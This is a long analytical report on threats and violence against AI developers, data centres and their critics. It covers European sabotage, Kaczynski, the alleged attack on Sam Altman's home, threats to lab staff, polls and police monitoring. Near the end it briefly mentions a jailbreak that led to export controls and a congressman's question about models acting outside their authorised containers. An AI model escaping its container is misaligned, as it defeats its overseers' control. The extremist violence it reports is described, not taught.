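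In Europe, saboteurs have attacked infrastructure rather than officials. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism (the view that technology must be destroyed, by violence if necessary), describes sabotage of power and construction sites in Germany and France. German attackers calling themselves Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") claimed an arson attack that stopped production at Tesla's car factory near Berlin for about a week in March 2024. In January 2026, another arson attack left about 45,000 Berlin households without electricity, some for four days. In a letter claiming responsibility, the attackers condemned fossil fuels and the energy consumption of AI and data centres. Germany's federal prosecutors took over both cases as suspected terrorism.

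In France, arsonists cut power to about 160,000 households around Cannes in May 2025, during the city's film festival. Anonymous anarchists claimed the attack and said they had also wanted to stop technology companies and research centres in the region. Prosecutors in Nice opened an arson investigation.

Most of the people who lost power in these attacks had nothing to do with AI. The Berlin attackers apologised to poorer residents, though they had little pity for the owners of villas. They seem to have treated ordinary households as acceptable casualties of an attack on industry, which is ruthless but differs from targeting people because of the group they belong to. In their letter, they also attack so many things that AI may have been a recent addition to an older list of enemies.

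### Local cost or group identity?

Of the six predictions, the one about threat fits data centres best, but it would fit a dispute over a landfill equally well. The prediction about group identity fits in a weaker sense. Residents do organise as "us" against an outside company, but "us" is usually a town or a neighbourhood. The chairman of one Virginia county's board declared it "ready to go to war" with Amazon, but the actions involved were renegotiating a contract and reconsidering the zoning of Amazon's land.

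Moratoria cover every data centre, however quiet or efficient, but this need not be the indiscriminate treatment that the theory predicts, because zoning always works by category. A town that bans slaughterhouses from residential streets does not inspect each one first, and people do not regard the ban as persecution. Some places have adopted data centre moratoria before any company applied. Harpersville, Alabama, imposed one after developers approached neighbouring towns, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that runs through 2031 because its water supply is limited.

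The evidence supports the other predictions less well. Authorities have used lawful powers to keep data centres out, but they have not tolerated violence against the people who approve or build them, and in Indianapolis they approved the data centre despite the neighbours' protests. Hundreds of counties have gone from complaining about data centres to excluding them, but very few disputes have led to violence. None of the research on data centres measured whether opponents dehumanise developers. The recorded complaints are overwhelmingly about water, noise and money.

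The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause of opposition to data centres. Planners in Fairfax County, Virginia, indefinitely deferred a proposed data centre in November 2022 after neighbours organised against it, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Fortune (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. Whether this counts against local cost as an explanation depends on the share of all Americans who live near one. If that share is also 8%, people who live nearby are no more likely to oppose data centres than Americans overall, but if it is 2%, they are about four times as likely. Distance is also a poor measure of cost, since a data centre can raise bills across a whole grid. However, a petition against one project in Tennessee attracted more than 500,000 signatures, and many of the signers probably had no personal stake in it. They may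 have been defending a principle, sympathising with the residents or expressing a general dislike of AI companies.

Changes in the law offer a better test. South Dakota passed laws in 2026 that require large data centres to cover infrastructure costs. If opposition comes from a conflict of interests, it should fall in states that protect households from these costs, compared with similar states that don't. If it comes from hostility to the companies as a group, it should hardly change. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that states pass such laws because opposition is already rising.

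A survey experiment could separate opposition to AI from opposition to the building itself. Researchers could describe a data centre with the same noise, water use and effect on bills to every respondent, but tell some that it would train AI models and others that it would store hospital records. Any extra opposition to the AI data centre would come from what people think of AI or its makers. The same survey could measure dehumanisation of developers separately from dislike of them, as Landry's team did with groups in conflict.

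Researchers could also follow campaigners after they win to see what motivates them. Most small groups form around a single project, so if local harm motivates them, they should break up once the developer has gone for good. Some have reason to stay together after a developer withdraws, because it may come back with a revised plan, as DC Blox did near Richmond, Virginia, three months after giving up its first one. A campaign that turned from the building to the people behind it, for instance by trying to drive a company's local employees out of town, would be stronger evidence of group hostility.

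## Threats and violence against AI executives and researchers

Opponents of data centres usually direct their anger at a building or the officials who approve it, but a few people have tried to kill those who develop new technology. Such attacks began long before modern AI, and the early ones give some idea of how attackers choose their victims.

### Bombs for scientists

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana, killed three people and injured 23 with 16 bombs that he mailed or planted between 1978 and 1995. The press called him the Unabomber, after the FBI's code name for the case, which began with bombs at universities and airlines. He believed that industrial technology had escaped human control and was destroying human freedom, and that people could be free again only if the whole system collapsed.

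In June 1993, two of Kaczynski's bombs maimed prominent scientists, the geneticist Charles Epstein and the computer scientist David Gelernter. Other victims had little to do with research. One bomb killed the owner of a computer shop in Sacramento, and another injured a university secretary who opened a parcel addressed to a professor. In 1995 Kaczynski wrote to Gelernter that many people bitterly resented the way "techno-nerds like you" were changing the world.

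That phrase, and the choice of a shopkeeper, fit the prediction that any member of a group becomes a target. But Kaczynski also killed an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, whose only link to Gelernter was a place in the industrial economy. He also had a practical motive, writing in his manifesto that he had killed people to get the public's attention. *The Washington Post* printed it in September 1995 after he offered to stop if a major newspaper published it.

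A Mexican group called Individuals Tending toward the Wild later drew on Kaczynski's ideas. In August 2011 it sent a parcel bomb to Armando Herrera Corral, who worked on technology transfer at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. The explosion injured him and a colleague, Alejandro Aceves López. The group feared that self-replicating nanomachines might one day consume all life on Earth, and it threatened other nanotechnology researchers. These scientists were probably little known outside their field. Although the bomb also injured a man it wasn't addressed to, the attackers seem to have chosen their targets for the subject of their research. That motive is closer to an objection to what the scientists did than to hatred of a people.

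### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It started a small fire on top of a metal gate, but nobody was hurt, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw it after travelling to the city to kill Altman. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

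The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Police found Moreno-Gama with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document headed "Your Last Warning". In the document, he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman, urged others to kill AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. He also wrote about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". On the day of the attack, he emailed a version of the document to his former college.

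The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes Molotov cocktails in American law. Barr (2026) reports in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that California has also charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of both Altman and a security guard at the house. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

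Police have also looked for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes their attempts to identify a young woman who called the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. A housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to the suspect.

In July his lawyer said that he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial, but that his lawyers were not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

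Gunfire also hit Altman's home within days of the firebombing. Nobody seems to have established a motive, so the shooting cannot be counted as an attack over AI.

If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, his document is a poor guide to what other people who fear AI might do, but it is still useful evidence of how he thought about Altman. It ends with a letter telling Altman that, if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". It makes no sense to ask a machine or an animal to redeem itself, so Moreno-Gama seems to have regarded Altman as a man who had done something terrible and could choose differently. That fits violence as punishment much better than dehumanisation.

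His list of targets also fits a complaint about conduct, since chief executives and investors decide what AI companies build. But the threat to kill anyone inside the headquarters doesn't fit, because it would have endangered a receptionist or a visiting electrician as much as the people who set the company's strategy.

### Threats to laboratory staff

Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee through the doors of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He showed a security guard an envelope marked with a senior executive's name, said that the executive was "going to be killed" and said that he needed to warn someone. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) describe the encounter in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, based on records they saw for *The Wall Street Journal*. It ended without violence or an arrest. By his own account, the man was passing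 on a threat rather than making one, so it is unclear whether he was hostile to Anthropic.

San Francisco police have also responded to several threats against ordinary employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Ellis and colleagues. In the worst case they describe, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children. He called this "punishment" for something he accused the company of stealing.

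The man's grievance, real or imagined, was about conduct, but he threatened children who could not have stolen anything. Extending blame to a family is typical of persecution, and threatening someone's children is also typical of people who want to frighten that person as much as possible. The wording of a single threat is not enough to distinguish these motives.

In November 2025, several months before the attack on Altman, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI had reportedly expressed interest in physically harming its employees. Briefly's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* quotes the company's internal message, which refers to employees but names no executive.

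Anthropic now routinely reports threats to police departments around the country and tracks people whose behaviour worries it, according to The American Prospect. In one reported case, the company informed the police after someone told Claude that they had an AR-15 rifle and that Anthropic's chief executive was in their sights. The person may have been testing the chatbot. If they were serious, they wanted to kill the chief executive but were still willing to talk to the company's chatbot, so hostility toward AI developers need not extend to their systems.

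Anthropic monitors protests as well as threats. When demonstrators outside a hotel moved their plans forward, a monitoring service gave the company about an hour's warning, and its security staff brought an executive in through a service entrance. This is sensible security practice, but it means that protesters and armed people can come to the attention of the same security team.

It is hard to say how common these threats and attacks are. Companies have reasons not to disclose threats, and newspapers are more likely to cover a threat to a famous executive than one to a junior engineer. Police records also include only reported incidents.

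### What protesters and bystanders said

Moreno-Gama had joined a group that wants to pause AI development until developers can guarantee safety, and he posted regularly on its chat server. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes how his online writing moved from an interest in AI safety to fear that AI threatened human existence, and then to praise for martyrdom. The group and many other organisations critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack. Stop AI had similarly distanced itself from its former associate the previous November, accusing him of assaulting a member and renouncing non-violence. It said it had warned the police and AI companies about him.

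These groups behaved differently from the neighbours who protected the Luddites. Stop AI reported one of its own members to the police before he had attacked any company. That report is better evidence of members' feelings than a public condemnation, which would prove little on its own because protest groups have a strong interest in being seen as peaceful.

Some strangers online were more sympathetic to the attacker. The Soufan Center, which researches security threats, found a limited but notable number of messages supporting him. There had been many more for Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) quotes one comment that "this should be a nightly occurrence".

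Moreno-Gama had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives in a podcast interview months earlier. According to Lubrano, he wrote in the document that police found, "I must set an example and demonstrate my sincerity in my message". If Luigi Mangione was his model, part of his hostility may have been to powerful executives in general. Health insurers and AI laboratories have little in common as groups, but an angry person can hold the chief executive of either responsible for deaths.

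### Three kinds of grievance

Mauro Lubrano, whose work covers the attack on Altman and the sabotage in Germany and France, divides hostility to technology into three kinds of grievance. In *Stop the Machines* (2025), Lubrano finds all three in two centuries of resistance to machines.

A material grievance concerns a person's livelihood. The Luddites' anger about wages and shearing frames is the classic case, and a translator who loses her clients to software has the same kind of complaint. This type of grievance is close to what psychologists call realistic threat.

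An ontological grievance is about the kind of life people lead. Someone may feel that technology cuts them off from other people and nature, or leaves them with no control over their own lives. This resembles symbolic threat but is broader, because a person can feel it without belonging to a group whose values are threatened. Kaczynski's complaint about lost freedom was mainly of this kind.

An existential grievance is the belief that technology will destroy humanity, nature or civilisation. Lubrano thinks the most violent form of extremism grows out of this belief, because its adherents have given up on reform. To someone who believes a machine will kill everyone, a better contract or a stricter regulator seems pointless, and almost any act to prevent it seems justified. Moreno-Gama's alleged writing about extinction fits this category.

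Fear of human extinction does not fit the theory of persecution well. Attackers in a pogrom feared for a group that their victims did not belong to, but extinction would kill AI engineers along with everyone else. Someone who fears extinction may therefore see developers as traitors to their own side, which is closer to how the medieval Church saw heretics than to how rioters saw Jews.

Most people with these grievances are peaceful. According to Lubrano, a set of beliefs turns a grievance into anti-technology extremism. The central belief is that every device, company and user is part of a single "megamachine", so nobody can reform technology piece by piece. Extremists also believe that they are defending nature or humanity and that an apocalyptic change is coming. They act alone or in small, leaderless cells.

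Lubrano has found these beliefs in three political movements, and they attack different people:

- Insurrectionary anarchists blame a technological elite. They mostly sabotage infrastructure, research centres and companies, and usually avoid killing.
- Eco-extremists blame everyone who lives a "hypercivilised" life. They favour indiscriminate violence, and their targets have included universities, banks and shopping centres.
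- Eco-fascists think technology has broken the bond between a race and its land. They attack people who are not white and those they regard as traitors to the white race.

The last of these is closest to ordinary persecution, but the victims are not developers. Lubrano's example is the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, in which a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart, most of them Latino. As in the research on automation and immigration, hostility partly about technology ended up directed at an ethnic minority.

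Moreno-Gama does not fit neatly into any of these movements. He came from a community that worries about one technology, and stopping advanced AI is a much narrower aim than destroying industry. Lubrano allows for this by describing anti-technology extremism as a flexible set of ideas not confined to the three movements. But a category that covers both Kaczynski and Moreno-Gama may be too broad to predict what either would do. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) makes a useful distinction between people whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one type of it, and people who add hostility to technology to some other extremist cause.

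### Harm without an author

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's account of the accountability gap starts from the harm AI does rather than the attacker's ideology. He argues that nobody is clearly responsible for this harm because AI spreads decisions across many people and systems. A worker may lose her job to software even though no executive decided to dismiss her specifically. An algorithm may deny someone benefits because of a choice made months earlier by a designer who didn't know the claimant existed.

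Research on political violence suggests that discontented people are more likely to act when they can name somebody to blame. The accountability gap leaves nobody to name. Veilleux-Lepage thinks this redirects blame rather than protecting people, because angry people look for whoever or whatever makes the system visible, such as a well-known chief executive, a councillor who voted for a data centre, or the data centre itself.

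He adds that AI is changing society faster than courts, regulators and unions can respond. People who have been harmed then conclude, often correctly in his view, that they have no legitimate way to seek redress, and a few may turn to violence. He says this makes violence possible but does not claim that it is enough to cause it. Hundreds of millions of people worry about AI, and he counts fewer than a handful of alleged attackers.

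This is close to an account of scapegoating, since the person attacked may have had little to do with the harm. It also overlaps with Peter Glick's argument about whom people blame for disasters. How misplaced the blame is depends on the executive's share of the harm, which is very hard to calculate because of the accountability gap.

The accountability gap helps explain the grievance of a claimant who cannot find out why a computer refused her benefits. It is a poor explanation for Moreno-Gama, because he feared a future catastrophe and thought he knew exactly who would cause it. The argument about slow institutions fits his case better, since someone who expects extinction soon would see no time to wait for legislation. The gap also exists outside AI. Large companies have always divided decisions among many employees, and a patient whose insurer refuses a treatment may never learn who refused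 it.

Veilleux-Lepage proposes a framework but has not tested it on a set of cases. Testing it would be difficult for now because, as Lubrano points out, nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of attacks on technology. Researchers have often classified even Kaczynski as an environmentalist.

### Leaders or any employee

These accounts differ on who is in danger. Under the theory of persecution, a junior engineer is at as much risk as Altman. On Lubrano's account, the target depends on what the attacker believes. An anarchist who blames an elite would attack its leaders, whereas someone who believes in the megamachine could justify attacking a researcher, a shopkeeper or a shopper. Veilleux-Lepage predicts that attackers will choose people who are visible and easy to reach.

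The accounts differ most clearly on what should happen when executives hire bodyguards. If attackers are hostile to developers as a group, they should turn to less well-protected employees of the same companies. If they choose whoever is visible, they may turn to people outside the industry. Veilleux-Lepage expects them to target local officials, who have little protection and whose votes allow a distant company to build nearby. If attackers are angry about a particular person's decisions, better security should prevent attacks rather than redirect them.

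The Soufan Center thinks the shift from executives to local officials has already begun, because some of the most threatening language it finds online concerns local decisions about data centres. However, the shooting at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis took place four days before the firebombing of Altman's home, so it cannot have resulted from security that executives added after the firebombing, though some had already increased their protection after the UnitedHealthcare killing. Disputes over data centres may be producing threats to councillors even if executives' security has not deterred any attackers.

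So far, the only serious attempt to kill an AI developer over AI targeted the most famous one. The people who threatened employees in general are not known to have tried to carry out their threats. This pattern supports Veilleux-Lepage's emphasis on visibility, but it would also be expected if attackers blame those in charge. It counts against the idea that all developers are equally at risk. With so few cases, a single attack on an unknown engineer would considerably weaken these conclusions.

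Researchers have reason to be concerned even if nobody hates them as a group. Kaczynski and the Mexican bombers attacked scientists, and Lubrano notes that extremists justify such attacks by citing researchers' role in keeping technological civilisation going. This justification is based on researchers' work rather than their identity, but it applies to everyone who does that work, so the distinction may matter little to them in practice.

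### Technological fear and support for violence

Individual attackers are too rare and unusual to show whether fear of technology leads to violence. Surveys cover far more people but measure only whether respondents approve of violence. According to GNET, a 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence* found "a robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults.

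This supports the prediction that people who feel more threatened are more hostile. But a robust association, meaning one that holds up under different analyses of the data, can still be weak. A third factor, such as distrust of institutions or a sense that society is collapsing, might also make people both fear technology and approve of violence. Political violence is also a broad category, so a respondent who fears AI may support violence over elections or immigration without wanting engineers hurt.

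In *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, Jan Zilinsky and Thomas Zeitzoff describe a scale that measures attitudes to social media, attitudes to AI and concerns about modern life. They tested it on two diverse samples of Americans and found that the three sets of attitudes go together as parts of a general suspicion of technology. People who scored higher on this general measure were more supportive of contentious action against technology companies.

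Political scientists use "contentious action" for a wide range of behaviour, from boycotts and marches to sabotage, so support for it doesn't necessarily mean support for violence. The finding that the attitudes go together is more informative. If people who dislike AI also tend to dislike social media and modern life, some of their hostility to AI companies comes from an outlook that isn't specific to AI developers. Treating developers as a newly hated minority would then be misleading.

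Support for political violence in the United States seems to be falling. Garen Wintemute and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, have surveyed Americans about it since 2022. That year about a third of respondents thought violence was usually or always justified to achieve at least one of the political aims listed, and a year later about a quarter did. *Do Americans support political violence?*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, reports that between those two surveys support decreased for 19.9% of respondents, increased for 14.2% and stayed the same for the rest. The researchers found a further decrease in mid-2026, after the attack on Altman and while views of AI were becoming more negative. Fear of technology may still have pushed some people towards violence, but if so, other influences outweighed it.

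People who said they had given up on politics were more likely to have grown more supportive of violence. This fits Veilleux-Lepage's argument that grievances about AI become dangerous when people see no legitimate way to get them addressed, although the question was about politics in general.

All these surveys probably overstate support for violence. Sean Westwood and three colleagues argued in 2022 that some respondents answer at random and others react to vague questions about violence without a specific act in mind. When they asked about specific crimes and allowed for inattention, support was far lower. They also found that these errors exaggerate the link between support for violence and other attitudes. Unless the researchers corrected for these errors, the association with technological fear may also be smaller than it appears.

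### Do people dehumanise AI developers?

No published study appears to have measured whether people dehumanise AI developers. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because dehumanisation distinguishes the theory of persecution from an explanation based only on fear and anger. Research on other groups suggests how such a study could be done.

A good study would randomly assign each respondent to rate one kind of person: the chief executive of an AI company, a junior researcher, an AI safety researcher, a cleaner at the company's offices, or the chief executive of a health insurer. Without the insurance executive as a comparison, researchers could easily mistake hostility to rich and powerful people for hostility to AI developers.

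Respondents would answer the dehumanisation questions that Landry's team used, and separate questions about anger and moral condemnation. They would also say how much harm they think the person has caused, and rate the person's capacity to plan and to feel. Those ratings would show whether respondents see developers as capable but unfeeling.

Questions about violence should describe a specific act. Respondents could read about a man who throws a firebomb at the target's home, then say whether they approve and what sentence he deserves. Approval is likely to be rare, so the sample must be large. If 3% of people approved, a survey of 1,000 would find about 30 of them, or about six for each of the five kinds of target. A survey of 10,000 would find about 60 for each, enough for a rough comparison. Researchers could also recruit extra participants from forums that oppose AI, but should analyse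 their answers separately from those of the general public.

To find out whether dehumanisation causes support for violence, the researchers would need an experiment. One group could watch engineers talk about their families and their doubts about their work, while another watches the same engineers explain how a product works. Landry's comparison group saw nothing, so showing the engineers to both groups would help separate the effect of what they say from the effect of seeing their faces. Measuring dehumanisation straight after the film and support for violence a week later would help show which changed first.

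If the theory of persecution applies to developers, support for violence against them should rise the more respondents deny their humanity, and should extend even to an AI company's cleaners. If the violence is a response to developers' conduct, support should rise with the harm that respondents think the person has caused. The letter to Altman suggests that the people most willing to see an executive punished may be those who think he fully understands what he is doing.

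## Public trust, state power and whether AI developers are a vulnerable minority

Prosecutors brought an attempted murder charge against the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home. Persecuted minorities often cannot count on the authorities to protect them in this way, and the theory predicts persecution where officials or neighbours permit the harm. Whether developers could lose this protection depends on how much the public dislikes them and how much power they have of their own.

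### Distrust of the people in charge

Americans have little confidence in the people who run technology companies. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that tech leaders came last among the groups the Pew Research Center asked about in November. The table lists that result alongside other polls from 2026, described in *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026), *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), and *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (SOFX, 2026).

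| Pollster | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, November | US adults | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% had confidence |
| Generation Lab for CNBC, August | Over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 | "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | 69% did not trust Altman |
| Anthropic, June | Americans | Trust in AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI | 15% trusted them |
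| AP-NORC, October | Americans | Pace of AI development | 64% said too fast |
| NBC News, reported in June | Registered voters | Opinion of AI | 46% negative |
| Generation Lab for CNBC, August | Over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 | Effect of AI on their careers | 45% expected a negative one |

The leaders of AI companies appear less popular than AI itself, but the survey questions differ too much for a direct comparison. Someone can find a chatbot useful while worrying about her job and doubting that Sam Altman will act responsibly.

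Young Americans distrusted all nine executives in the Generation Lab survey. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir did worst, with 81% choosing "don't trust". Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him. About three-quarters distrusted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Slightly fewer distrusted Altman, although Anthropic presents itself as the more responsible company. Respondents may have been judging technology executives as a class, as the theory would predict. Or many may never have heard of Amodei or Karp, in which case their distrust could reflect reasonable caution about giving strangers control of something dangerous, rather than prejudice.

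When people know what a company has done, their feelings about it seem to depend on its conduct. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and people wrote thank-you messages outside its office (The Nerd Stash's *California Residents Write Thank-You Messages Outside Anthropic Office*). About three dozen people protested at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters over its dealings with the military (Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*). The two groups treated AI companies in the same city very differently. But both groups were tiny and self-selected, so they don't represent the public.

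Distrust of a company is also not the same as hostility to its employees. In Britain, three in five people have a negative view of AI firms (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). Tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, yet few people would call bookmakers' employees a persecuted minority. Americans don't distrust technical experts in general, either. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center found that 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests.

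Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* finds distrust of AI brands almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, net trust (the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it) averages about +50.

### Money, access and a way out

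Unlike middleman minorities, AI companies are not politically weak. Abrams notes that before the 2026 midterm elections, some of the largest technology companies spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months, nearly twice their rate in 2020. They spent more through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections.

The president also listens to the leaders of AI companies. Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, travelled to China with Donald Trump in May 2026. In September the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The industry negotiates the terms of its own supervision, an influence that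 moneylenders in the Pale of Settlement never had.

In December 2025 the pollster Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters how much they trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 55% answered "not a lot" or "not at all". Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published the poll as *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026). Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, thinks the blurred line between government and industry makes violence more likely, because people stop expecting either to listen.

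Medieval Jewish lenders also had access to power, but only while the king found them useful. Anthropic's experience in 2026 was somewhat similar. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published in February, Amodei (2026) pointed out that his company had been the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. After the dispute over surveillance and weapons, the government labelled Anthropic a national security threat.

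Anthropic could challenge its US security risk label in court, which a medieval lender could not have done. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and other organisations filed a brief supporting the company in June. The state also used the label to punish one company for a position it had taken, while that company's competitors continued to work with the military. The case is evidence that the state can turn on an individual developer, but it does not show that the state is hostile to AI developers as a group.

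Leaving the group is much easier for a developer than for a member of an ethnic or religious minority. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist at Google, resigned in protest at the company's conduct and became a journalist who investigates the industry, according to The American Conservative. By contrast, a Jew who wanted to escape the restrictions of the Pale of Settlement had to give up their religion, and often their family. An attacker might still hold a former developer responsible for past work, but that grievance would be about what the person did.

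### Laws aimed at what companies do

Congress and regulators have also begun to act against AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 over possible violations. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later in October that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A company that had deceived nobody could comply with these demands at some expense and continue operating.

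Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has been more combative. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), he told Amodei that Anthropic's answers about several cybersecurity incidents were insufficient. He had asked for the logs and how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted computing environment meant to confine it. His questions are hostile, but they all concern particular events.

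The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, is a harder case because it does not distinguish between careful and careless developers. The act, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI systems. If so, thousands of people would have to stop their current work, whatever their safety record.

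The bill would still ban an activity. It would apply to anyone who built a forbidden system, including a hospital or a bank, and an engineer who moved to another kind of software would face no penalty. Being able to avoid a penalty this way doesn't rule out persecution, because persecutors have often offered their victims a way out too. Medieval heretics, for example, could recant. But the Church required them to give up a belief, while the bill would require companies to give up a product that the bill's sponsors think could hurt everyone else. The sponsors could be badly wrong about the danger of AI without being prejudiced against the people who develop it.

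### Employees without an executive's power

Most people who work for AI companies do not have their leaders' access to presidents. The polls covered leaders and companies, so they do not show what the public thinks of a junior engineer. The industry's enthusiasm for AI has also harmed some employees. In April 2026 Meta and Microsoft cut 23,000 jobs between them in a single day, and both gave investment in AI as the reason, according to The Next Web (2026).

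People who work in an AI company's buildings can differ greatly in pay and influence. The American Prospect found Anthropic advertising for a security intelligence specialist at $180,000 to $230,000 a year. Meanwhile, guards who patrol the buildings of Anthropic and OpenAI had authorised a strike over pay, and their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour, or about $46,000 a year for full-time work. An attacker who saw everyone in the building as the enemy would reach the guards before the engineers, though the guards have no say over what the company builds.

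Foreign staff have the least freedom, because an engineer whose visa depends on her employer cannot resign as easily as Poulson did. Foreign staff at Anthropic also came under a government order in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the company to block every foreign national, including its own employees, from using two of its models (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). The order was a response to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check all its users' nationalities, so it shut the models down for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

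This order cut people off because of their citizenship rather than anything they had done, and a foreign dentist lost access just as a foreign engineer did. If some AI developers ever become a vulnerable minority in the United States, the immigrants among them are the most likely to, and the cause would probably be hostility to immigrants more than hostility to AI.

### When critics become the suspects

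Police and intelligence agencies have shown more interest in the industry's opponents. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* is based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. A report from New York warned that AI could lead to large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED could not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public FBI or Homeland Security guide to domestic extremism.

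The New York analysts were partly thinking of the Zizians, a small group obsessed with the danger of AI, three of whose members face murder charges. They expected "paranoid views regarding AI" to spread after the group's trial. WIRED notes that milder versions of the same fear are common among AI safety researchers and at the leading AI companies. Michaël Trazzi, who organised a march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, told reporters that the companies' own chief executives say the risk is real (Futurism). A police category based on that fear would therefore include some of the people it was meant to protect.

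A bulletin from Philadelphia covers an even wider range of activity. In December 2025 the city's fusion centre warned that extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres, though it admitted that it had no specific information about plans to do so in the area. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) lists the signs of increased danger that the bulletin gave to police. They included small acts of vandalism, but also calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills", which is a complaint that ordinary residents might make at a council meeting.

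The Philadelphia police replied that such assessments are meant to keep officers informed, "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. Neither answer explains why a complaint about a bill should count as a warning sign. The bulletin grouped white supremacists, anarchists and annoyed customers together as one threat, which is the kind of grouping that Tajfel and Turner expected in intense conflict.

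Fusion centres have treated other movements similarly. 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* describes bulletins that try to connect political opponents of Flock's surveillance cameras with people who destroy the cameras. The suspicion may therefore come more from the centres' habits than from their attitude to AI in particular. WIRED also sees a political cause, since the Trump administration has invested heavily in AI and has told the Justice Department to pursue people with "anti-capitalist" and other disapproved beliefs.

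Persecution requires severe harm. Being watched does not meet that standard, and none of these reports describes anyone losing their liberty for criticising AI. Critics also have support from members of Congress, hundreds of county governments and much of the public. A small protest group has much less protection, especially if the police come to see its members as potential terrorists.

### What Anthropic watches

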